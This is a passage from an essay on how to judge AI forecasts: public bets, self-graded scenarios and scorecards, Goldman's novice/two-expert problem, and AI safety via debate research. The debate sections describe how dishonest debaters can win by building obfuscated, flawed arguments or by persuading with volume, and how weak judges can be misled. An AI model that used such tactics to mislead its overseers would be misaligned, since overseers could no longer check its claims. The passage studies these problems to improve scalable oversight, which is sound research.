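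Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

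The three hardest tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of them even if it manages the other seven. If AI had an independent 95% chance at each of those seven, it would fail at least one about 30% of the time, and Brundage would then need at least two of the hardest three.

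At 10 to 1, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. It makes sense for Marcus if he puts Brundage's chance anywhere below 91%, and the two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Readers therefore could not convert a Brundage win into a likelihood ratio. Outside forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

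The bet is still open, and its outcome depends heavily on a panel of judges with wide discretion. If the Millennium Prize Problem proof that Todd describes holds up, Brundage could offer it as the Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to decide whether solving a famous problem counts as "paradigm-shifting" and how much people contributed. After the bet began, a mathematician raised concerns, and the two men narrowed the task that requires AI to convert proofs into a form that computers can check. It now covers 20 papers that rely mostly on mathematics already in formal libraries, and AI must get all 20 right.

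The strongest part of the agreement is that both men accept that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus's later writing may make it harder to hold him to this. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that success on a fixed set of tasks is not enough to establish general intelligence. The two positions are compatible, since strong evidence need not be conclusive, but if Marcus lost, he could still argue that general intelligence had not been established.

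### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group estimates how fast real events are progressing relative to the story, because the scoring rules for forecasts require probabilities and the story gives none. If a development comes 10 months into the story but takes 20 months in reality, the pace is 50%.

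AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months late. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

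The overall figure depends on how the authors combine their 15 numerical predictions. They average within categories first, because seven of the predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A pace of 65% moves the story's ending from the end of 2027 to mid-2029, while a pace of 84% moves it to mid-2028, so a choice made while grading can shift the date by a year. The authors' reason for their method is sensible, but their case would be stronger if they had fixed the method when they published the story.

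Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central path in the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% when measured against the curve they published, which contained an error. The 104% figure is more useful for judging the model, but 66% is the fairer grade for the public prediction, because nobody outside could have held the authors to a curve they hadn't published.

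Forecasters do not always grade themselves generously. In late 2025 an outside reader, in *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario. The AI 2027 team marked themselves down on how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that they had changed their minds more about the level of help than about its rate of growth. By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, though he relied on a later update by the AI 2027 team.

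The best-known opponents of the "AI 2027" forecast are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In late 2025 members of both camps published a joint statement of their shared views. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some everyday tasks. They also agreed that a truly human-level AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon.

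High benchmark scores therefore do little to show which camp is right. AI's effect on the speed of research would be a better test, since the scenario in *AI 2027* requires that effect to be large.

### Two measures of task length

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* criticized forecasts based on METR's time horizon. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released on the tasks their own staff gave to AI. By his reading, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. People who extend METR's trend using general capability scores get figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Todd, for example, had estimated that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

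These numbers measure different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and for faulty tools. METR also counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the particular code might be up to ten times faster. If the difference were the full tenfold, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. With a doubling time of four months, its lag behind the trend would fall from 20 months to seven.

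Naam's stronger claim, however, is that the gap is growing, which a constant difference in how people measure time can't explain. He finds that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Benchmark progress may be becoming less useful in practice, or researchers may have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. METR's second developer trial had the reverse problem because participants withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most.

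Both sides could accept another year of rising benchmark scores and another year of messy company data without changing their minds. A question that separates them has to fix the kind of work and the way of timing it:

> In October 2027, will OpenAI's best model complete at least 80% of internal research tasks that take a person one hour? Staff will submit real tasks before any model has tried them. An outside evaluator will draw 300 at random, keeping the same mix of work as in October 2026 and dropping any tasks that independent reviewers consider impossible or unclear. People who know the code will time the tasks. Graders will not know whether a person or a model did the work. If OpenAI has not given the evaluator access by July 2027, the question is void.

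A threshold of one hour would separate the two views. Starting from 16 minutes, doubling every four months gives 128 minutes after a year, while doubling once gives 32. The evaluator should first repeat the October 2026 measurement with the same method, since Naam's 16 minutes includes his own adjustments. Naam and a defender of the trend could then each record a probability that the result will exceed one hour. The evaluator could also run the model on METR's tasks to check that the benchmark trend had continued. Without that check, a result below one hour would not show whether progress on practical work had diverged from progress on benchmarks.

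### Who keeps the score

People who choose which predictions to score can get almost any result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest" public claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, four of them as misses. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Expert panels, by contrast, have mostly expected AI to progress too slowly. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem until around 2054, according to Todd.

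Both findings can be true at once. Suppose AI reaches a milestone in 2028, and forecasters' dates follow a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of four years. The median forecast is four years too late, and only 16% of forecasters named a date that was too early. But a list of the boldest 5%, those who named the earliest dates, would contain only dates before mid-2025, all of them too early.

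A ledger of hits and misses also doesn't record how close a miss was, so a claim that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

The only prediction marked correct in the ledger is the Olympiad gold, listed as a flat prediction by Yudkowsky. He had given it about a 16% chance, which was a better forecast than Christiano's but still meant he expected it not to happen. Scorekeepers can also distort the record by writing the criteria afterwards. Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger's editors judged this by whether the number of radiologists fell, and it rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes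 his advice, but it doesn't directly test whether AI reads scans better.

The annual State of AI Report avoids one of these faults by grading every prediction it makes. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 made between 2018 and 2025. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can say whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be excellent for long shots and poor for near certainties. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives five forecasts at about 80% and five at about 20%, so a calibrated record would have roughly four hits in the first group and one in the second. But its own author graded all ten, with a lot of help from AI models.

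Letting an opponent pick the question introduces another bias. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had chosen the Olympiad because it was where the two disagreed most. If someone looks through a hundred of a forecaster's probabilities and challenges the worst one, the forecaster will look less accurate than they are. A fairer method is for each side to choose half of the questions. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay series that predicted human-level AI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict on an unfinished prediction, as a safeguard.

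### What stakes add

Betting money gives people a reason to read the wording closely and makes it expensive to overstate their confidence. A bet shows only whether each side's probability is above or below the break-even point, not what that probability is. The amount matters too, because $10,000 means little to some people and a lot to others. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

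Long bets also tie up money. The trader who pushed down the Olympiad market thought the trade was a bargain but regretted locking up funds for years. The parties to the growth bet avoid this by holding no money in escrow, so they have to rely on one another's reputations until 2034. They adjust the payments for inflation, but explosive growth might make the people who bet on it so rich that their winnings would matter little to them, which gives them a reason to bet less than their confidence would justify.

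Winning a bet also does not ensure that anyone changes their mind. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* names an adjudicator in advance, but also asks readers how to turn a win into "people actually updating". Having both sides write down, before the result, how they would change their views if they lost would help more than a larger stake.

Bets on catastrophe have a more basic flaw because nobody can collect after human extinction. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first and get back a larger sum if everyone survives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 bet of this kind by a donor to animal charities, covering the period to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom.

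However, a payment now in return for a larger one later is a loan, and a worried person can get one elsewhere. Suppose a bank lends €10,000 for three years at 8%, so the borrower owes €12,600 at the end. The bank can't collect after extinction either, so a worried person who can borrow on these terms has no financial reason to promise a sceptic more than €12,600. If the sceptic asks for less, someone with no fear of AI would accept too, because the loan is cheap. So no repayment amount can both attract a worried person and show that they are worried. People may still accept worse terms because they can't borrow or want to make a public point, but then the odds reflect those motives as well as their beliefs.

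The alternative is to bet on a question that is central to the disagreement and will be settled while the winner can still be paid. Christiano tried this with Yudkowsky by offering a bet that put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky expected the world to end before any such boom, so he could win early only once the end looked too close to leave time for four more years of growth. Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end of the world, on somewhat arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying.

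## Non-expert judges of competing expert arguments

Most of the bets and predictions in the previous section are still open. Ministers, investors and voters who have to decide now can't wait for the outcomes, and few can evaluate the technical arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they trust enough to decide who is right. Goldman thinks a novice can have good reasons to believe that one expert's case is better without being able to follow either case. He therefore rejects the conclusion of some philosophers that a novice's trust in an expert must be blind.

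### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what other experts think of the two experts' competence, including their degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because much of any expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice can't check. But the novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If Alice answers every objection and Bob leaves most of hers unanswered, Alice probably knows more, even if the novice doesn't understand the objections. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness has them too.

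Counting the experts on each side is easier, but it can mislead. Suppose experts are twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. An undecided novice should then move from 50% to 67% confidence after learning that one expert believes the claim, and to 80% after learning that a second expert reached the same view independently. But if the second expert was just as likely to follow the first whether or not the claim was true, the novice should stay at 67%. Goldman shows that this holds even for followers who agree with their leader only 40% of the time. The same problem affects credentials, since experts award them to people who have mastered what the experts already believe. Judging how independent two AI researchers are also takes some knowledge of the field, which a novice lacks.

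Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have funded work on more promising drugs. In disputes about AI, however, both sides often have money or a reputation at stake.

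Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. A novice who repeatedly sees someone get such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy.

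### What a scored forecasting record supplies

Forecast questions are designed so that their answers become easy to check. Hardly anyone in 2021 could say whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but the answer was in the news in July 2025. A scored forecasting record therefore directly provides Goldman's fifth kind of evidence, an expert's track record, and proper scoring rules measure it more precisely than an informal reputation does.

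A track record can also help with some of the other kinds of evidence. If two experts have answered many of the same resolved questions, a novice can see whether they tend to make the same mistakes, and so how much weight their agreement deserves. The title of superforecaster is a credential based on accuracy rather than colleagues' approval. If an expert's errors mostly go in one direction, the record reveals a bias, whatever its cause. But a record doesn't contain the experts' arguments, and it can't show whether an expert has a financial interest in the next forecast.

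Goldman's examples also make track records look more informative than they usually are in forecasting. He points out that rocket scientists had countless ways to attempt a moon landing, so they are unlikely to have found one that worked by luck. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so luck accounts for much of a short record. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out the records of the experts they are judging. Many prominent people in the debate about AI have few scored forecasts or none, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100, so novices have to rely on the arguments in these cases.

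### Debate as a procedure

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure for making arguments easier to judge. They wanted to use it to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check, but human experts could also follow its rules. The procedure is a zero-sum game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge who knows less than the debaters then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

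The procedure works by narrowing the dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Bob can ask Alice how many there are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and check one number, although a full explanation of her error would cover the whole range.

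Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. Without an opponent to expose errors, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since people are not reliable algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

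Irving and colleagues' central claim about real debates is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie and with whatever the judge can check, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one contradiction. They tested this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that the debaters could see and the judge couldn't. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If the honest debater points out the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass, the liar has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. They found it extremely difficult to lie once everyone knew how to play, but they didn't count wins.

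"AI Safety via Debate" reports a game between two computer programs, judged by an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit before the game began, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the game. This supports the practice of fixing predictions before an argument starts, although a game in which nobody can lie about the pixels is much easier to judge than most disputes.

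Honesty also loses its advantage if one debater is much stronger than the other, or if judges refuse to give up false beliefs. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob could expose Alice's false count because he knew which half was wrong. Sometimes an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. For instance, a computer can quickly show that the product of two enormous primes is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 20 ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does. If only one does and he picks a range at random, he has a 95% chance of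 picking one where Alice's claim is true, in which case the judge will side with her.

Beth Barnes described in 2020 how dishonest debaters, in debates between people, built long, flawed arguments about physics problems, and their opponents couldn't locate the flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A judge can't simply reject every long argument in which nobody can find an error, because many correct arguments are also long.

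Forecasts of AI's effects can put critics in the same position. If an economist predicts explosive growth with a model that has 20 assumptions, a critic may be confident from experience that such models give wrong answers, but unable to identify the bad assumption. The critic may be right, but to an onlooker this looks the same as having no answer.

An earlier solution was to make the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater could then win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But this loses much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to write out or check the whole argument.

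### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks an argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The protocol no longer requires the critic to find the flaw in the argument.

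Suppose Alice, the prover, has a 20-step argument with one false step, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob says that exactly one step is false and gives each step a 95% chance of being true. In the simplest version, Alice picks a step and says that 95% is too low, and the judge checks that step. She gains 0.05 (1 minus 0.95) if the step is true and loses 0.95 if it is false. Because she can only guess, she has a 19 in 20 chance of picking a true step, so her average gain from the obfuscated argument is now zero.

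Now suppose that all 20 steps are true and Bob gives the same estimates just to avoid conceding. Alice gains only 0.05 whichever step she picks, because Bob can deny the conclusion by doubting each step a little.

Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence are easier to defend. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. To deny that most studies support the drug, Bob has to claim that at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. If he doubts them all equally, he gives each a 75% chance of being sound. If they are all sound, Alice gains 0.25 by picking any one.

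These two arguments differ in their stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*. For the drug studies, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. For a chain in which every step has to be true, *ρ* is the number of steps, here 20.

In the full protocol, Alice can break the chosen subclaim into smaller ones, and the judge checks only the last of these. She also earns rewards for catching Bob in inconsistencies between rounds, and the stakes rise with each round so that catching him late makes up for earlier losses. With *d* rounds of subdivision, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For two rounds, this is 1/64 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/8,000 if *ρ* is 20, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

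The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments. If an honest prover can support a claim only with a fragile chain of reasoning, the estimator can defeat it, because the protocol can't distinguish that chain from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. It would seriously limit the protocol's use in disputes about AI risk, where people on both sides of the 2023 collaboration argued from lists of conditions that would all have to hold.

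The guarantee also requires an honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the computation that the proof allows the estimator by more than eight, so a round can't have many. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. Most importantly for a novice, the theorem concerns average rewards over many debates. It shows that debaters trained this way would have a reason to be honest, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

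A moderator could still borrow part of the method. The moderator could ask a critic how likely each assumption is to be true, instead of which one is wrong, and then ask the other side which of those probabilities are most mistaken.

### When the debaters hold a text the judge can't see

Debaters much cleverer than the judge are hard to recruit, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In many early experiments, the debaters could read and quote from a long story, while the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it without reading it. Researchers often compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong.

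In the earliest studies, two published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that arguments for competing answers didn't help people with hard reading-comprehension questions, even when each side could respond to the other. Later studies gave judges more opportunity to benefit from the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Debate had no advantage over consultancy when the debaters were AIs. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found large gains with AI debaters, but only in comparison with judges who were given no arguments.

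| Judges | Debaters | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| People, 2023 | AI | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| People, 2024 | AI | No arguments | 60% | 88% |
| AI models, 2024 | AI | No arguments | 48% | 76% |

The two gains of 28 points don't show how much the clash between the debaters contributed. Anyone who hasn't read a story will probably answer better after seeing accurate quotations from it, whoever chose them. Comparing debate with consultancy is a better way to measure the effect of the clash, because the adviser can also quote the story.

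But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline when the consultant has to defend an answer it doesn't believe. If the organisers assign the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. Real experts usually choose their own side. If a sincere expert is right 80% of the time, a novice who always follows that expert will be too. Hearing two opposed experts is an improvement only if it makes the novice right more often than that.

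### When the debaters only reason better

In many disputes about AI, experts and interested onlookers can read the same papers and benchmark results, but the experts understand them better. Experiments that hide a story from the judge provide little evidence about such disputes, because a judge who sees the decisive quotation may not need to follow any difficult reasoning.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper, describes debate's gains over consultancy in that study as smaller than those in the hidden-story experiments. The 2026 paper concentrates on questions with verifiable answers, and compares debate with consultancy and with simply showing the judge an answer. It concludes that debate helps weaker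 judges, a more encouraging result than those from 2024, at least for subjects where someone can check the answer.

Judges also rarely start with an open mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether disputed factual claims were true. Some judges watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds, using reference sources, and could question either one. Others talked to a single AI consultant that had to defend an assigned position. All judges recorded a verdict and a confidence level before and after, so the researchers could see whether they had changed their minds. The researchers concluded that debate helped people assess the claims. This experiment resembles a dispute between AI forecasters more than a quiz about an unfamiliar story does, though the debaters still had sources to quote.

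*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that researchers have to account for what judges believed before the debate. In results that don't account for those beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), cutting its errors by more than a third. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

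The total number of right answers can hide how often debate misleads a judge. If a judge starts with 85 right answers out of 100, and debate corrects eight wrong answers but makes the judge abandon three right ones, the total rises to 90. If debate corrects eight but makes the judge abandon 14, the total falls to 79. A novice who already has a reasonable opinion needs to know both how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it leads judges away from right ones.

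Weak judges may do better when the experts cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger groups were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between sophisticated opposing arguments, and that strong judges can learn from the disagreement. They tested this on only one pair of advisers, because the judges of a second pair didn't differ enough in ability.

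This result offers some support for adversarial collaboration. However, the two advisers may agree on something false, and without a continuing argument the judge has less reason to suspect an error. Opponents who have held their views for years are also less likely than two language models to reach a consensus.

### Persuasive debaters

Debate helps a judge only if true arguments are more convincing than false ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems are now more persuasive than very skilled people. Their four pre-registered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from laypeople to professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised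 for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies that point the same way. In one set of large experiments, the number of facts in a model's answers mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the listener. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, since another study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

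These experiments don't show that AI made people's beliefs less accurate, since someone who changes their mind after learning several relevant facts may have good reason to. The persuader also had no opponent to point out errors or omissions, as it would in a debate.

The finding does weaken one of Goldman's signs of expertise. Suppose an AI system makes ten points in the time its human opponent needs to answer two. A novice who counts unanswered points will see eight in the AI's favour, even if all eight are false. The same could happen if both experts are human but only one uses AI to prepare replies. Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that giving both sides the same word limit and time to answer would be a partial remedy.

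Equal limits wouldn't remove the influence of presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a design that could help isolate this influence. A language model writes each debater's turn from two plans. The first fixes the evidence, the opposing claim and the conclusion, and the second controls how the turn is written. If judges reach different verdicts when only the second plan changes, they must be responding to the presentation. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate. Organisers of a forecasting debate could reduce differences in presentation by having a model rewrite both experts' arguments in one plain style before the judge reads them.

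### From known answers to forecasts

In the debate experiments, the organisers knew the right answer and could score the judge immediately, but a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters could still establish that the coin is fair, which would justify a forecast of 50%, but they couldn't work out how it landed by narrowing their dispute.

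A debate about AI can likewise settle the claims about the past and present that a forecast depends on. For example, an opponent could have corrected the superforecasters who overlooked Minerva's MATH score in 2022 with a single quotation, much as debaters do in the hidden-story experiments. But both sides may agree on the scores so far and still disagree about whether the trend will continue, which the judge can't look up.

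Detailed scenarios are also hard to judge through debate. If a process involves no chance, debaters can check a claim about its end by repeatedly splitting the process in half, as with the prime numbers. But Irving and colleagues note that this fails when chance affects each step, because a dishonest debater can choose a run of luck in which every step looks plausible. If a story about AI has 12 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 28% chance of coming true, yet a judge who examines any one step will find nothing wrong with it. An opponent can respond with an equally plausible story that ends differently, but a dishonest opponent could use the same reply against a good forecast.

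Forecasters also tend to combine many weak pieces of evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. They admit that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that this would need testing.

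Judges of forecasts should therefore give a probability instead of naming a winner. The optimist and the sceptic from the beginning gave a benchmark question 70% and 20%. A judge who ignores their arguments and splits the difference will say 45%. If one of the two forecasters has the right probability, the judge is 25 points away from it, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the expected Brier score. A judge who instead adopts one side's forecast adds nothing if they chose correctly and 0.5², or 0.25, if they didn't. Choosing a side beats splitting the difference only for judges who identify the better forecaster more than 75% of the time.

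A judge who knows how reliable their own choices are can do better by moving only part of the way.

| How often the judge identifies the better forecaster | Forecast when favouring the optimist | Forecast when favouring the sceptic | Amount added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 0.0625 |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.0600 |
| 84% | 62% | 28% | 0.0336 |
| 100% | 70% | 20% | 0 |

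If judges were as good at this as they were at choosing answers after the human debates of 2023, hearing the arguments would remove nearly half of the added error. If they were right only 60% of the time, hearing the arguments would hardly be worthwhile. We can't tell which accuracy is more realistic from the debate experiments described here, because none of them tested judges' forecasts against how events turned out.

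The 2022 tournament comes closest, since its superforecasters heard the experts' arguments before making forecasts that organisers could later score. The arguments mostly failed to persuade them, and their forecasts on the AI questions would have been more accurate if they had moved towards the experts' forecasts. But the tournament had no group that made the same forecasts without hearing the experts, so it can't show whether hearing them improved the forecasts.

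Researchers could run a proper test fairly cheaply because the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have already written long explanations of their forecasts, and some of those questions have since resolved. Researchers could pair panelists who strongly disagreed and randomly assign judges to see the two probabilities alone, with the explanations, or with each panelist's earlier scores. Comparing the last two groups would test Goldman's suggestion that track records are the best evidence. Each judge would first have to make their own forecast and say whether they already knew the outcome. Language models could serve as judges only if their training data ended before the questions resolved.

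The test would need many questions. In the same example, a judge who identifies the better forecaster 84% of the time should need about 120 independent questions to get two standard errors ahead of someone who always splits the difference. A judge who is right 60% of the time would need about 1,600. Recruiting more judges couldn't make up for having too few questions.
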